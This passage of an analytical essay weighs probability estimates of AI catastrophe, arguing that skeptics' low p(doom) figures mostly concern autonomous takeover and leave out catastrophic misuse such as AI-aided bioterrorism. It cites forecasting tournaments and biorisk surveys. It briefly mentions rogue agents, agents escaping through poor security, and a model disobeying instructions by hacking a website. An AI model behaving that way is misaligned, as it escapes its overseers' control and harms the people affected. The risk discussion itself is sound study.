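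An agency skeptic has trouble correcting such a number because he can't tell how much of Amodei's 10% to 25% comes from machines taking over, which he doubts, and how much comes from people using bioweapons, which he may not doubt.

### The argument against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability. They explained why in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and repeated the argument more briefly in 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think nobody has a sound basis for these estimates of existential risk. They therefore object to governments using them to justify limiting people's freedom, though they accept in principle that a unique event can be assigned a probability.

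One possible basis for a probability estimate is a *reference class*, a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

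A probability estimate can also rest on a reliable theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. There is no comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle AI.

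Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with neither basis gains little by pointing to his record, because a good record on ordinary events is almost no evidence that he can forecast very rare ones. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never goes below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the second forecaster's answer is 10,000 times too high. His scores will hardly suffer, because such events make up a tiny part of his forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that he is worse under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

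Some scoring rules also penalize underestimates very heavily. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Someone who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to report the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also inflates the estimates, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

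This is a strong argument against trusting any precise figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A commenter on the essay asked how it could call the forecasts unreliable and yet be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Marcus had made a related point in *p(doom)* in 2023, writing that a danger we can't estimate well can still kill us. He added that nobody can really estimate the danger from synthetic biology either, yet people sensibly take precautions.

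Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of probability estimates. Some defences against misuse easily meet this standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening DNA orders costs £100 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. If a government values each life at £1 million, screening is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of an attack without screening is above 1 in 50,000. People whose estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 can therefore support the same law.

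Estimates matter more when a policy is expensive. A ban on open-weight models might cost far more than DNA screening, so deciding on a ban would require knowing whether the risk is nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, which nobody knows. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, says people only really care about p(doom) as it relates to specific decisions. This seems right, and it means an estimate can be good enough for one policy but useless for another.

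### Does the argument apply to misuse?

The argument applies less to misuse, which requires neither superintelligence nor a loss of control. Terrorists and hackers have been attacking people for decades, so a forecaster can start with how often they try and how often they succeed, then consider how AI might change those rates.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, could do far more damage if AI gave it step-by-step help with designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading it. The cult wanted to kill on a huge scale and had money and trained scientists, yet its subway attack killed fewer than 20 people. The case supports both sides, because AI might have corrected the cult's technical mistakes, but the cult might also have failed anyway for reasons that better advice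 wouldn't fix.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a method from insurance. Insurers have to price terrorism risk even though large attacks are rare, and the American government's terrorism insurance programme gives them a scenario to work from. *Dark Speculation* proposes similar step-by-step scenarios in which a terrorist uses AI. It starts from Holden Karnofsky's observation that hardly anyone both knows how to make a bioweapon and wants to use one. AI could teach people who want to use one but don't know how to make it.

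A scenario like this may just replace one guess with several smaller ones. But researchers can test some of those, as they did in the laboratory trial with novices, while nobody can run a trial of a machine takeover.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) estimates harm from terrorism using the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity, much like the formula for marginal risk. It predicts that AI will increase the number of attempts and improve the plans, but that severity will remain limited because attacks are still hard to carry out.

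The paper also shows how quickly a reference class can go out of date. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. A prediction for 2021 based on the 2020 figure would have been too low by a factor of 21, even though AI did not cause the increase. If AI changes who can carry out attacks, past attacks will be an even worse guide.

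Forecasters could also use the astronomers' method of estimating the frequency of large events from small ones. Suppose that one attack per decade kills at least 1,000 people, and that attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. An attack that kills at least a million people would then happen about once in 10,000 years, which gives a 0.2% chance over 20 years. If attacks become only five times rarer with each tenfold increase, the chance is 1.6%, which is eight times higher, and nobody can check which assumption is right.

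The method is also less reliable for terrorism than for asteroids. Large asteroids differ from small ones mainly in energy, but a contagious virus does harm in a different way from a truck bomb, so the record of bombings may be a very poor guide to pandemics.

Past attacks perhaps provide enough evidence to argue about whether the probability of misuse is nearer 1% or 0.01%, but not enough to defend an estimate of 1% over one of 2%.

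Estimates of the probability of misuse should probably count only catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, in keeping with the idea of marginal risk.

### The figures from LeCun and Marcus

LeCun says any guess about p(doom) is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Lists of such estimates often put his figure below 0.01%, apparently because he once said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. The two comparisons suggest very different probabilities. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century were 5%, an event a tenth as likely would have a 0.5% chance, which is 50 times 0.01%.

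LeCun was even calmer in October 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said the recent incidents with rogue agents were totally preventable and blamed them on bad design and poor oversight. He said the agents at OpenAI were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

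Obedient agents would be no protection against misuse, though, and none of LeCun's remarks puts a number on that risk.

In *p(doom)*, Marcus separated extinction from catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills perhaps 1% or more of the population (about 80 million people today). He thought extinction might be vanishingly unlikely but that the chance of catastrophe "seems a lot higher". He included attacks by bad actors in both and didn't give a figure for either.

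Marcus has since given a figure for extinction. The notes for a May 2025 podcast, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, describe it as a debate over whether p(doom) is around 50% or below 1%, and Marcus argued for the lower figure. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". He recalled telling Shapira that catastrophe seemed likely but extinction did not.

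Marcus raised his estimate because of a person rather than a new AI system. He feared that somebody with great power and little caution could spread AI that he didn't know how to control, and he had Elon Musk in mind. This would be misuse if the person meant to cause harm, but if he were merely reckless, it would be a loss of control that depended heavily on one man's character. So nobody can say how much of the 3% is misuse. Marcus also wrote that attacks with homemade bioweapons could do a lot of damage before somebody stopped them.

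In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, warned on television that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that viewers needn't worry about that scenario. He complained that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. That is a good objection to forecasts of extinction, but it doesn't apply to catastrophe as he defined it.

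| Who | Estimate | Of what | Does it include misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None | – | – |
| LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom, without a stated threshold | Unclear |
| Marcus, 2023 | "A lot higher" than extinction | Death of 1% or more of humanity | Yes |
| Marcus, July 2025 | About 3% | Extinction | Partly |

None of these skeptics has given a number for catastrophic misuse. People who cite them as evidence that the risk is low are mostly citing their views on extinction.

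### Adding misuse to loss of control

Let a be the probability that autonomous AI causes a catastrophe, and m the probability that people cause one by misusing AI, over the same period and with the same threshold. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − a)(1 − m). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − a)(1 − m).

The figures below are illustrative and aren't anyone's estimates.

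| Autonomous AI (a) | Misuse (m) | Total | Misuse alone as a share of a + m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 11.8% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |

Suppose LeCun convinces someone who holds the estimates in the first row that autonomous AI is a hundred times less dangerous than he thought. His total falls from 11.8% to 2.1%, less than a sixfold reduction, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from misuse. If he had started with m at 0.1%, the same change of mind would have reduced his total about fiftyfold.

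The total risk of catastrophe can never be lower than the risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who puts the total at 0.01% must also put the risk of catastrophic misuse at 0.01% or less, and needs an argument for that estimate that doesn't depend on machines lacking goals.

The probabilities a and m must use the same threshold, which is easy to overlook. A machine that took over might kill everyone, whereas most terrorists couldn't do so even if they tried. So m is probably much smaller for extinction than for the death of 1% of humanity. If doom means extinction, a skeptic can truthfully say that misuse adds almost nothing to p(doom), but a listener may wrongly conclude that it adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe.

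### What shared causes would change

The two dangers are unlikely to be independent. Rapid progress in AI could make both worse, and so could bad computer security, which makes it easier for agents to escape and for thieves to break in. War may be another shared cause. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes, with substantial uncertainty, that more conflict among smaller states and armed groups would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Governments at war might also rush to put AI agents in charge of things before they can control the agents.

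The overlap between the two risks has little effect on the total once someone has settled on a, the probability of a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI, and m, the probability of one caused by misuse. With a at 10% and m at 2%, the total is 12% if the two catastrophes never happen together, 11.8% if they are independent, and 10% if misuse causes a catastrophe only in futures where autonomous AI does too. The uncertainty about a and m is far greater than this two-point difference.

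Shared causes matter much more when someone changes his mind. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly, with a at 20% and m at 4%, or to stall, with both at zero. The averages are 10% and 2%, as in the first row of the table. If a skeptic becomes certain that progress will stall, both drop to zero. If he instead becomes certain that people will keep control of even very capable AI, a drops to zero but m stays at 2%.

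How far a skeptic can justifiably lower his estimate of misuse depends on why he is a skeptic. If he doubts what AI can do, he has some reason to lower it, though less for hacking, because models would keep their current skills even if progress stalled. If he is confident that people will stay in charge, he has hardly any reason to lower it.

### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run the best-known attempts to get probability estimates from groups instead of individuals. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events, and the other 80 were mostly experts on particular risks. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too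 unreliable to inform policy* calls the tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind but considers its results unreliable.

The tournament asked about extinction and also about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI causes, by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
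| Catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |

The lower threshold raised the superforecasters' median nearly sixfold and the AI experts' fourfold. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

The tournament didn't give a separate figure for misuse of AI. Engineered pathogens had their own question, so participants may have disagreed about which question covered a terrorist who makes a virus with a chatbot's help. The 2.1% therefore isn't an estimate of m or of a. We can conclude only that a superforecaster who gave that answer, and who counted misuse as harm caused by AI, believed m was at most 2.1%.

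Narayanan and Kapoor think that if people trust any of these numbers, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have generally done better than subject experts. But they say even these may be vast overestimates, because the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. This criticism seems fair for takeover scenarios, but it would be less fair to an estimate that started from the number of past bioweapons programmes.

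Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so the Institute ran a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half concerned about AI and half skeptical. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median skeptic gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the Institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

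The threshold is so high that the study provides little information about misuse. A skeptic who gave 0.12% could consistently believe there was a 5% chance of a terrorist killing 50 million people with the help of AI, since humanity would almost certainly recover.

The Institute came much closer to measuring misuse in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% without further advances in AI. It was 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With that same AI capability, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, it was 0.4%.

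The chance of at least one such epidemic in 20 years is higher than these yearly figures. If the yearly probability y stays the same, the 20-year chance is 1 − (1 − y)^20.

| Situation | Yearly probability | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No further advances in AI | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.5% | 26% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 7.7% |

On these figures, AI more than quadruples the 20-year risk, and the defences remove most of the increase. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's enthusiasm for screening, but the specialists were judging a package that also included safeguards on the models, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider brittle.

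The 26% figure is a poor estimate of the probability of catastrophic misuse, for three reasons. A human-caused epidemic can start with a laboratory accident as well as an attack. The specialists were also guessing what a good test score would mean in practice, and the laboratory trial suggests that it may mean little for novices. Finally, the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 8,000 times higher than 100,000 deaths.

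The study can still be used to estimate m roughly. If one in 100 of these epidemics grew large enough to kill 10% of humanity, the yearly probability of one that large would be 0.015% with advanced AI, or 0.3% over 20 years. The 20-year probability without AI would be 0.06%, so m, the amount AI adds, would be about 0.24 percentage points. Adding a skeptic's 0.1% for autonomous AI gives a total of 0.34%, of which misuse makes up about 70%. If one in 1,000 epidemics grew that large, m would be about 0.024 percentage points, and misuse would make up only about a fifth of the total.

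Nobody knows whether one in 100 is anywhere near right, and the calculation covers only biology. But it shows that a skeptic has to judge how often an epidemic caused by terrorists would be enormous. If he thinks this would hardly ever happen, he can accept the specialists' figures and still believe that catastrophic misuse is very unlikely.

### Asking how instead of how likely

In a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers express much of the same distrust of p(doom) as Narayanan and Kapoor. They describe themselves as supporters of technological progress with no special knowledge of AI. They have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse, and they think seemingly precise probabilities of catastrophe often hide doubtful assumptions. They doubt that AI is close to acting on motives of its own, but they write that software "need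 not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", because governments and criminals can use it as a tool.

They think the debate pays too much attention to extinction. Their example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study that looked for ways AI could cause extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out nuclear war only because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. A nuclear war that AI helped to start would therefore add nothing to p(doom) in the strict sense. This is a good reason not to use p(doom) as the measure of how dangerous AI is.

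The Breakthrough Journal essay is less convincing when it calls the idea of misalignment incoherent. Its objection is that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys instructions by hacking a website. People do use the word loosely, but the two cases are easy to tell apart by whose intention the harm serves. The bioweapon case belongs in m, and the hacking case belongs in a.

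The paper recommends examining the actual routes to a catastrophe. It predicts that the new risks will look much like the old ones, and that the useful interventions will be less sweeping than either side of the debate supposes. This approach suits misuse well, since an attack has steps that defenders can block. But it can't entirely replace probabilities. A government with money to secure either laboratories or power stations has to judge which attack is more likely, even if it never writes down a number.

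The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) takes a similar approach. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. Casper, Kamachee and their co-authors examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack carried out with AI. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may happen.

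These predictions avoid part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. An estimate that the risk is 1% can be defended whether or not an attack happens, but a prediction about how the first attack will happen can be proved wrong. However, the predictions don't address how likely an attack is, so all nine could be correct whether m is 10% or 0.1%. They also can't be tested unless a major attack happens, and that attack would be only a single case.

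A government can use a pre-mortem to check whether it is making one of the mistakes described, long before any attack and without agreeing on how likely an attack is.
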